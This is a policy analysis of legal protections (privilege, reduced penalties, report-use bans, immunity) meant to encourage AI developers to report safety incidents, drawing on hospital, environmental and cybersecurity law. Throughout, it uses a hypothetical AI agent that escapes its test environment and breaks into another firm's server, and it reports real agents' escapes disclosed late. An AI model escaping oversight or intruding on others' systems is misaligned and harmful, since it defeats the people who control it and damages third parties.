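Under the US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can collect reports of errors, analyse their causes and send the results to a patient safety organisation, which compares incidents from many hospitals. This material is privileged, so regulators, the boards that discipline doctors and patients suing the hospital generally can't obtain it. A criminal court can use it only if a judge reads it privately and finds that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case and isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

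Congress tried to stop hospitals from hiding ordinary evidence this way. The privilege doesn't cover medical records, bills or other original documents, and a hospital can't make an existing document privileged by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. In the server case, an equivalent law would protect the developer's analysis of why the agent escaped but leave the transcript and the network settings available to the firm.

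Courts have still had to decide what the privilege covers. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida* (2017), the family of a severely injured patient asked for the hospital's reports of adverse incidents. The hospital had put them in its patient safety system and claimed the privilege. Florida's Supreme Court ordered the hospital to hand them over because state law required it to keep such reports whether or not it took part in the federal system. A similar privilege for AI developers might not cover incident reports that California or New York requires them to file.

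The evidence on results comes mostly from hospitals' own opinions. In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and most of those said the organisation's feedback had helped prevent further incidents. Their answers don't show how many patients avoided harm, or whether the hospitals would have done the same analysis without the privilege.

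### Companies that report their own pollution

Environmental audits are a closer comparison with AI evaluations, because companies decide whether to look for their own violations. Under its Audit Policy, the EPA waives the part of a fine based on a violation's seriousness if the company finds the violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. If the company meets every condition except systematic checking, the EPA reduces that part by 75%. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law.

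The policy doesn't generally keep the disclosure secret or stop other people from suing. In the model, it mainly reduces L, the loss from a bad result, and has less effect on q, the chance that somebody uses the result.

*Corporate self policing and the environment* compared all 551 companies that disclosed violations under the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 companies that did not use it but were caught breaking environmental law in the same period. Large companies were more likely to use the policy. Companies mostly used it to disclose that they had failed to file required reports, not to disclose serious emissions or breaches of permits. An AI developer might likewise disclose that it filed a document late but not that an agent escaped.

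*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) was more positive. It found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to comply better and improve their environmental performance. Regulators had also shifted enforcement away from these companies, and Toffel and Short concluded that the lighter treatment was deserved. An earlier version of the study, from 2008, found that facilities that made this commitment had fewer abnormal events causing toxic pollution. But the evidence was strong only for facilities with clean records, and the study found no such effect at those with a worse history.

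These are among the few findings based on more than the number of reports. But they don't show that the policy caused the improvement, because well-run companies may already have been more willing to disclose. A regulator could reasonably use disclosure as one sign of a careful company, but the 2008 result suggests that it shouldn't relax inspections of a developer with repeated incidents.

Many US states went further than the EPA and gave companies a privilege over their environmental audits, immunity from penalties for violations they disclosed, or both. Another study by Short and Toffel, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found some evidence that immunity led to more disclosure but none that privilege did. It also found that companies were more likely to disclose after a recent inspection or enforcement action, but the study of 551 companies found no evidence that inspections had an effect.

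The result for privilege suggests that keeping audits out of court may not be enough. A company can keep a privileged report to itself, but it has to disclose a violation to benefit from immunity.

### The cybersecurity law that keeps almost expiring

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the government. These are technical details such as how an attacker got past a security control. Nobody can sue a company for sharing them in line with the Act, which also protects companies from competition-law claims over such exchanges. Sharing them with the government doesn't waive a privilege or trade-secret protection, and the public can't get them through FOIA.

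In the server case, the tool calls that show how the agent broke in would probably qualify as indicators, but the developer's emails about earlier escapes would not. The Act protects the developer from being sued for sharing the indicators, but the injured firm can still sue over the intrusion. Regulators may not use shared indicators to take action over a company's "lawful activities", though a regulator might argue that breaking into another company's server is not lawful. Law enforcement may also use indicators to investigate certain crimes, including serious threats of violence, identity theft and theft of trade secrets.

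The law was due to expire in September 2025. It has lapsed twice since then, and Congress has renewed it only for short periods, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The latest extension runs to 11 December 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a free-speech provision, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

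On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the procedure for a large package that may include the defence bill. Its text was still under negotiation, according to *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026). The long-term renewal had therefore not yet become law.

Business groups say the uncertainty is dangerous. In a July letter, several associations told House leaders that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws with AI, depends on the law's protections. Such groups naturally want the protections to continue, and their letters aren't evidence of how much sharing would stop without them.

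One official report suggests that legal protection isn't enough by itself. In 2024 the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that the number of indicators shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, while the Act was in force, partly because a major contributor stopped taking part.

### Did legal risk suppress research at Meta?

The aviation figures concern people who fear for their own jobs. Allegations against Meta suggest more directly how a large technology company may react when its research becomes a legal risk.

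In September 2025 the Washington Post reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality. They alleged that Meta's lawyers had screened, edited and sometimes blocked such research after Frances Haugen, another former employee, leaked internal studies in 2021. They also alleged that the company had suggested involving lawyers so that attorney-client privilege would cover sensitive work, and had advised researchers to avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher, said he had been told to delete a recording in which a German teenager described adults sexually propositioning his younger brother.

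Meta replied that the employees had stitched a few examples together to fit a false narrative. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division since the start of 2022 on social issues, including young people's safety and well-being. It also said that if companies collect data from children under 13 without a parent's verified consent, privacy rules require them to delete it.

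The number of approved studies shows that research continued, but it doesn't show whether lawyers changed the questions or the findings. Privacy law could explain why Meta deleted a recording, though it wouldn't explain advice to avoid certain words.

In October 2025 a judge in Washington, DC, considered similar claims about research on teenagers' use of Meta's social networks. She held that Meta could not use attorney-client privilege to withhold some messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to remove or limit findings. She relied on an exception for legal advice that furthers a crime or fraud. Meta said that these were routine discussions with lawyers and that nobody had deleted any findings.

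If the allegations are true, they support both sides of the argument over limits. Meta would have had less reason to restrict the research if nobody could use it in court, and the $375 million verdict in New Mexico may make other companies more cautious about studying their products. But the employees also say that Meta already had a legal protection, privilege, and used it to hide findings instead of doing more research.

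### Where AI differs

The Danish law protects individual workers. An air traffic controller who reports her own mistake keeps her job, but the law doesn't give her employer immunity from lawsuits. AI developers are companies with lawyers and large budgets, and they can decide whether a test happens. The Danish figures are therefore better evidence for protecting an engineer who admits leaving a connection open than for protecting the company that employs him.

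Very few companies also develop the most advanced models. Denmark had more than 6,000 licence holders in 2003, so its regulator could publish statistics without revealing who had reported what. If an AI regulator published an anonymous report about 1,200 agents sharing a message board, people in the industry would know which company was involved. But a regulator with so few companies to supervise could check whether each one had run the required tests, which makes a duty to test more practical for AI developers than for thousands of small businesses.

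Commercial rivalry makes confidentiality more important for AI developers than for airlines, which gain little from learning that another airline's pilot misheard an instruction. A promise that regulators won't impose fines doesn't stop competitors from using a report, so developers would want limits on competitors too. The public would also need some way to tell real trade secrets from results that are merely embarrassing.

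Fear of legal action may also not be the main reason developers report late. According to CNA, OpenAI and other companies often disclosed their agents' escapes weeks or months afterwards, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Some companies may have feared the consequences, but others may not have noticed what their agents had done. A limit on use would not help companies notice escapes, but better monitoring would.

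The White House's AI task force seems to be treating developers differently from potential victims. Citing a spokesperson, CNA reports that on 12 November the task force discussed national standards for developers to report safety incidents, as well as ways for banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences". The spokesperson's account mentions no such protection for developers.

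The biggest practical difference may be that people can repeat an AI test. Nobody can recreate a near collision between two aircraft with the same crews and weather, so the original report may be irreplaceable. If the developer in the server case has kept the model and its test set-up, an independent expert could repeat the test and measure how often the agent escapes. The injured firm would then lose less if the law protected the first transcript.

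This works only if the firm can get access to the model and the law allows the new test. A ban on derivative use might block the new test if the protected transcript was the only reason anyone thought to run it. A new run also can't show what the developer's staff knew before the intrusion, so the firm would still need their emails about earlier escapes.

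## What protections have been proposed for developers?

Proposals to protect developers range from keeping their incident reports secret to barring lawsuits against them. The main federal AI bills of 2026, as their sponsors describe them, would require developers to report more and give them little protection in return. The RISE Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would go much further by blocking some claims against developers that publish enough about their models.

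The table shows the usual form of each protection, starting with the weakest. Legislators could change any of these terms.

| Protection | Whom it binds | What triggers it | What ends it | Derivative use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential filing | The agency that receives the report | Filing a report the law covers | Publication, or a lawful demand from a court or Congress | Allowed |
| Reduced penalties | The agency that offers them | Prompt disclosure and repair | Serious harm, repeat violations, concealment | Allowed |
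| Ban on using the report | Government authorities, and courts if the law covers them | Filing a truthful report on time | False or late reporting | Allowed unless the law forbids it |
| Evidentiary privilege | Opponents in court, sometimes regulators | Making a record for the protected purpose | Sharing the record too widely, or relying on it in court | Seldom arises, because opponents don't see the record |
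| Immunity from suit | Anyone with a covered claim | Meeting the law's conditions | Breaking the conditions, or recklessness | Allowed, but no help in winning a covered claim |

An agency that offers confidentiality or a smaller penalty mostly limits its own powers, but a privilege or an immunity takes evidence or a legal claim away from people who never agreed to it, such as the injured firm in the hypothetical server case.

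### Confidential filing

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). The Commerce Department would decide which models are capable enough to be covered. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* says developers would have to report dangerous activity within seven days of discovering it. Dangerous activity includes attempts by a model to evade human oversight and capabilities that could enable cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A high score on a hacking test might therefore trigger a report even if the agent never left its test environment.

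The bill has protections for sensitive, classified and security-related information, but it lets the department share reports with intelligence agencies and law enforcement. A report kept from competitors could therefore still reach a prosecutor. For the most serious incidents, the department would also have to notify congressional leaders within 48 hours, so more people could leak the news. Developers could file an initial report and complete it once they understood what had happened, which would make early reporting somewhat easier.

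Confidentiality offers little protection to a developer that mainly fears a fine or a lawsuit. But the bill's supporters are more concerned with what the government knows. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, said the government needs "a reliable window" into models that are developing dangerous capabilities. Confidential filing also puts the injured firm at very little disadvantage, because the firm can still demand the transcript from the developer in discovery.

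The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced on 23 July with co-sponsors from both parties, would require independent audits and incident reports. Larger developers would have heavier duties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill developed from a June draft that set penalties of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). At the maximum rate, a developer that hid an incident for two months could owe about $60 million if regulators counted every day of delay. Neither the sponsors' public statements nor the press coverage mentions a limit on using the audits and reports against the developer.

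The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to the office of its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan has since been reworking it to override only weaker state laws and to expand incident reporting, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Under that version, a developer might file similar reports with the federal government and California under different confidentiality rules.

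Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Sponsors will then have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't become law.

### Smaller penalties for developers that report and repair

A regulator can promise a lower penalty to a developer that finds a fault, reports it promptly and fixes it. The EPA's Audit Policy works this way for pollution. The regulator can still use everything in the report as evidence and to find other evidence.

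In their January 2026 paper on auditing AI developers, Brundage and colleagues recommend "targeted safe harbors" for good-faith safety research and auditing. The protection would apply only if the auditor followed established best practices, and they want to avoid a "liability gap", which presumably means harm for which nobody is liable. A regulator could apply this approach to penalties by fining a developer less for a fault that an audit found and the developer corrected, with no reduction for serious harm or bad faith.

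A developer might look for a lenient auditor to get the discount. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement that would prevent this, along with compulsory disclosure of financial ties. They also want a body that audits the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, similar to the one that oversees the accountants of US listed companies.

Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, suggested on 12 October that auditors could report to company boards while the government kept its ability to check compliance and enforce the law, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. He did not propose leniency for developers that pass an audit or correct the problems it finds.

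A discount is also worth little where penalties are small or don't exist. The FTC, for example, usually has no fine to reduce for a first violation, though it could offer a shorter or less demanding order instead.

Private lawsuits cause a similar problem. In the invented example from the previous section, the developer's net benefit from testing was $8 million and its expected loss was $10 million, so it didn't test. Suppose that $10 million of the possible $50 million loss comes from penalties and the rest from lawsuits. If the regulator cuts penalties by 75%, the possible loss falls to $42.5 million and the expected loss to $8.5 million, which is still more than the benefit, so the developer still doesn't test. Even if the regulator waived the penalties, the developer would only break even.

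Leniency may matter more for criminal charges, which are more frightening. The Justice Department already promises not to prosecute many companies that voluntarily report their crimes, cooperate and repair the damage, unless there are aggravating circumstances. On 5 November 2026 it announced a task force that will develop guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct involving AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The guidance could settle whether a developer that reports a break-in by its own AI agent gets the same treatment.

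### A ban on using the report

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 could serve as a model for AI. It limits how authorities may use companies' reports to CISA for enforcement, and it bars anyone from obtaining those reports in discovery or using them as evidence. The same bar covers documents that the company created solely to prepare a report, but not other records. In the server case, a similar law would protect the developer's account of what went wrong, but the injured firm could still demand the transcript and the network settings.

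One objection is that developers would hide damaging facts in protected reports. Supporters can reply that without the ban, people might not write those facts down at all, and that the firm can still question the engineer who made the mistake.

A ban that also covers derivative use is harder to apply, as US criminal law shows. In *Kastigar v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors who compel testimony under immunity and later charge the witness must prove that their evidence came from an independent source. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran. In 1990 a federal appeals court set aside his convictions because witnesses at his trial might have drawn on his televised testimony, and the prosecutor eventually dropped the case.

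If a developer's protected report about an AI incident became news, a regulator might struggle to show that its investigators and witnesses had learned nothing from it. This would give the developer a reason to report early and publicly, before anyone could collect independent evidence. Legislators could reduce this problem by allowing the use of evidence derived from the report, or by exempting from protection any record that existed before it.

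Two bills from the autumn of 2026 would use investigation boards instead of protected filings. The ROOT CAUSE Act, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 18 November, would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board within CISA. The board could not regulate companies or enforce the law. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* makes the broader claim that nobody would face liability based on the board's findings.

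Under the first description, the board wouldn't decide who was at fault, but the injured firm might still quote its findings to a jury. The second would amount to a ban on using the findings. A developer deciding how much to tell the board would need the bill's exact wording, and would also want to know whether any ban covered the documents it had handed over.

Senator Ed Markey's bill from September would create a separate five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also set up a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. Anonymity could work less well for the few developers of the most advanced models than for the thousands of organisations that suffer cyberattacks.

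### GovAI's proposed pilot

In its policy brief of 18 September 2026, the research organisation GovAI recommended "piloting safe harbor arrangements" to encourage early and candid reporting. Under the same proposals, developers would have to report near misses, including those in training and evaluation, and preserve specified data. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, the repairs would be checked, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry.

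A safe harbour could encourage developers to be more frank in reports the law already requires, because frankness is much harder to mandate than the report itself. For example, a developer could meet California's brief reporting requirements while leaving out the most useful details.

The other duties would make it harder to abuse the protection. If developers had to keep their logs, an investigator could compare the report with the transcript. A developer that left out an earlier escape could lose the protection. If the safe harbour covered only the report, the injured firm could still get the logs.

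GovAI gives some evidence that the present rules don't work well enough. Several jurisdictions already had reporting requirements, yet the public learned of the recent incidents through independent research and disclosures by developers, breached companies and government evaluators. EU rules require neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. These facts are a good argument for wider duties and outside investigations, but a weaker one for a safe harbour, because they don't show that developers stayed silent out of fear of punishment.

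A pilot could help settle that. The agency running it could compare the periods before and during the pilot, looking at how long developers took to report incidents and how many incidents outsiders found first. It would also need to check whether the reports contained more than the law required. The results would be uncertain, because there are few developers and their models change quickly. It would help to set an end date in advance, so that developers couldn't treat a temporary promise as permanent.

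### A privilege for safety tests

A new privilege could let a developer withhold its evaluation records from an opponent in court, whether or not it had reported anything. Courts have occasionally recognised a similar protection, which lawyers call the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal court refused to make a hospital give a patient's side the minutes of meetings where staff had reviewed his care. The court thought doctors wouldn't criticise each other's work frankly if the minutes could end up in a lawsuit.

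Most developers would have trouble relying on the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), the federal appeals court that covers California refused to apply it to a cruise company's routine safety reviews. The court reasoned that companies have many other reasons to do such reviews, above all to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. It didn't decide whether the privilege exists in other kinds of cases.

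State law would often matter more. If the injured firm in the server case sued for negligence in federal court, the court would normally apply a state's rules on privilege. California's courts can't create new privileges, and in *Cloud v. Superior Court* (1996) one of them refused to recognise this one, so developers there would have to ask the legislature for it.

A legislature could copy the hospital privilege, which protects the analysis of an error but not the original records. It would then have to decide whether an AI transcript counts as analysis or as an original record. An evaluator creates the transcript specifically to study safety, so a developer could argue that it is part of the analysis. But it is also the only direct record of what the agent did, so protecting it would hurt a firm seeking evidence far more than protecting an engineer's later memo about the cause.

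As with work-product protection, a developer that shows the jury its favorable test results should lose the right to withhold the unfavorable ones. Critics can also object that a company may keep a privileged analysis to itself. Supporters would answer that a private analysis can still lead to repairs, which is true if the people making the repairs are allowed to read it.

### Immunity and the RISE Act

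The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers immunity from some civil claims in return for disclosure. The immunity would cover errors by an AI product that a "learned professional", such as a doctor or a lawyer, uses while serving a client. If the product gave a doctor wrong advice and the patient suffered harm, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally not the developer.

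To qualify, the developer would have to publish a model card, which covers matters such as the model's training data, intended uses and performance in evaluations, and a model specification, which sets out the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer could remove trade secrets unrelated to safety from these documents if it explained why. It would also have to tell professionals about the product's known limits and failures. Immunity would end if the developer didn't update the model card and specification within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. It wouldn't cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

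The bill will expire at the beginning of January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Supporters of the proposal argue that professionals already have a duty to check the tools they use, and can do so only if developers explain how those tools fail. They also point out that a developer gets no immunity unless it publishes this information. Opponents can answer that a doctor who has read a model card still can't inspect the model, and that the developer is in a much better position to fix it. Disclosure is also optional, so a developer with an embarrassing model could keep its documents private and accept the risk of being sued.

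Immunity wouldn't necessarily keep test results out of court. The patient could argue that the developer had found a serious failure during its own evaluations and hadn't published it within 30 days. To prove that, the patient would want the same test records as in an ordinary negligence case. The developer might also avoid tests that could reveal a failure it would have to publish, so the bill would work better alongside a duty to run specified tests.

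On 30 September 2026, some senators from both parties instead called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI, arguing that this would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents (Grande, 2026, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*).

Congress could also make immunity fairer by compensating the people whose claims it blocks. It did so for vaccines in 1986, when it restricted lawsuits against manufacturers and created a compensation fund financed by a tax on each dose. An AI fund would need a similar source of money and rules for which harms it covers. Those rules would be much harder to write than the ones for vaccines, because AI agents can cause so many kinds of damage.

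### Whom does the November advice protect?

On 12 November 2026 the Super Intelligence Force advised federal agencies to limit companies' liability after some cyber incidents. The task force asked for the limits to last 12 months, with a possible extension. Reports disagree about which companies it meant. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report based on Bloomberg's, says the aim was to encourage AI companies to report serious security incidents. An unnamed official told Bloomberg that agencies' standards for responding to such incidents might be out of date and discourage companies from sharing information.

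Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for companies whose defences AI has overwhelmed, quoting the task force's reference to "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". CNA, citing an administration statement, also links legal relief to providers of critical infrastructure and treats reporting standards for AI developers separately.

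The narrower reading is more likely because the words Geller quotes fit a bank or hospital that an AI agent has attacked, not a company whose own agent escaped from a test. The accounts may also overlap, because an AI company can be a victim, as Hugging Face was in July.

This reading also fits better with what the task force had told developers a month earlier. On 10 October it warned that it would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*. A week later its head, Jay Clayton, said of AI products that hack government or private websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," as quoted in MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Bloomberg saw the November advice as a change from threats to incentives. If the advice covers only victims, the administration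 may not have changed its position on developers.

The advice has little legal force of its own. The task force coordinates federal policy and has until about 1 February 2027 to deliver its recommendations to the president. Agencies can follow the advice without new legislation, because US courts rarely review a decision not to bring an enforcement case. An agency can also reverse its decision later. No public report shows that any agency has adopted the advice. The FTC's position would matter most, since the agency often acts against companies with poor data security, and its chairman attended the meeting.

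Federal restraint would not bind the states or private claimants. Iowa and Kansas, which are suing OpenAI, elected new Democratic attorneys general in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The advice would not stop the new attorneys general from continuing those cases.

### Three of the designs in the server case

Suppose the agent's intrusion cost the outside firm $3 million and a regulator could fine the developer $2 million. The developer reports the intrusion within three days of hearing about it from the evaluator. Without protection, the developer could owe $5 million in total.

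**Reduced penalties.** If the regulator cuts the fine by 75%, the developer owes $3.5 million in total. The regulator loses $1.5 million in fines but gets an early report and a repaired test environment, and it can still use the transcript. The firm keeps its whole claim and may even be better off, since the regulator could make the discount conditional on the developer telling the firm what the agent did. The developer saves money but has told a regulator about an event that the firm might never have noticed, so the discount may not persuade the developer to report.

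One proposed protection bars use of the report itself but allows use of evidence found through it (derivative use). The regulator can read the report, then demand the transcript and configuration files under its ordinary powers, and it may still be able to impose the full fine. The firm can obtain the same records but not the developer's written explanation that an engineer skipped the network check, so it has to learn that by questioning the engineer. The protection helps the developer fairly little if the logs are complete, and more if its explanation was the only clear account of the mistake.

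If derivative use were forbidden and the regulator had known nothing before the report arrived, it might lose the case altogether. Its position would be much stronger if the firm had detected the intrusion and complained first.

**Immunity in return for disclosure.** The RISE Act would not apply, because no professional was using the agent to serve a client. If Congress extended the Act's terms to safety tests, the firm would lose its $3 million claim unless it could prove that the developer had been reckless or had broken a condition of the immunity. The regulator could still impose its $2 million fine, since the immunity covers only civil claims by injured people. The developer would save more than under a reduced fine, but only if it had already published what it knew about its agents' attempts to escape. If another agent had escaped in the spring and the developer had left that out of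 its documents, the firm could argue that the developer had lost its immunity before the server test began.
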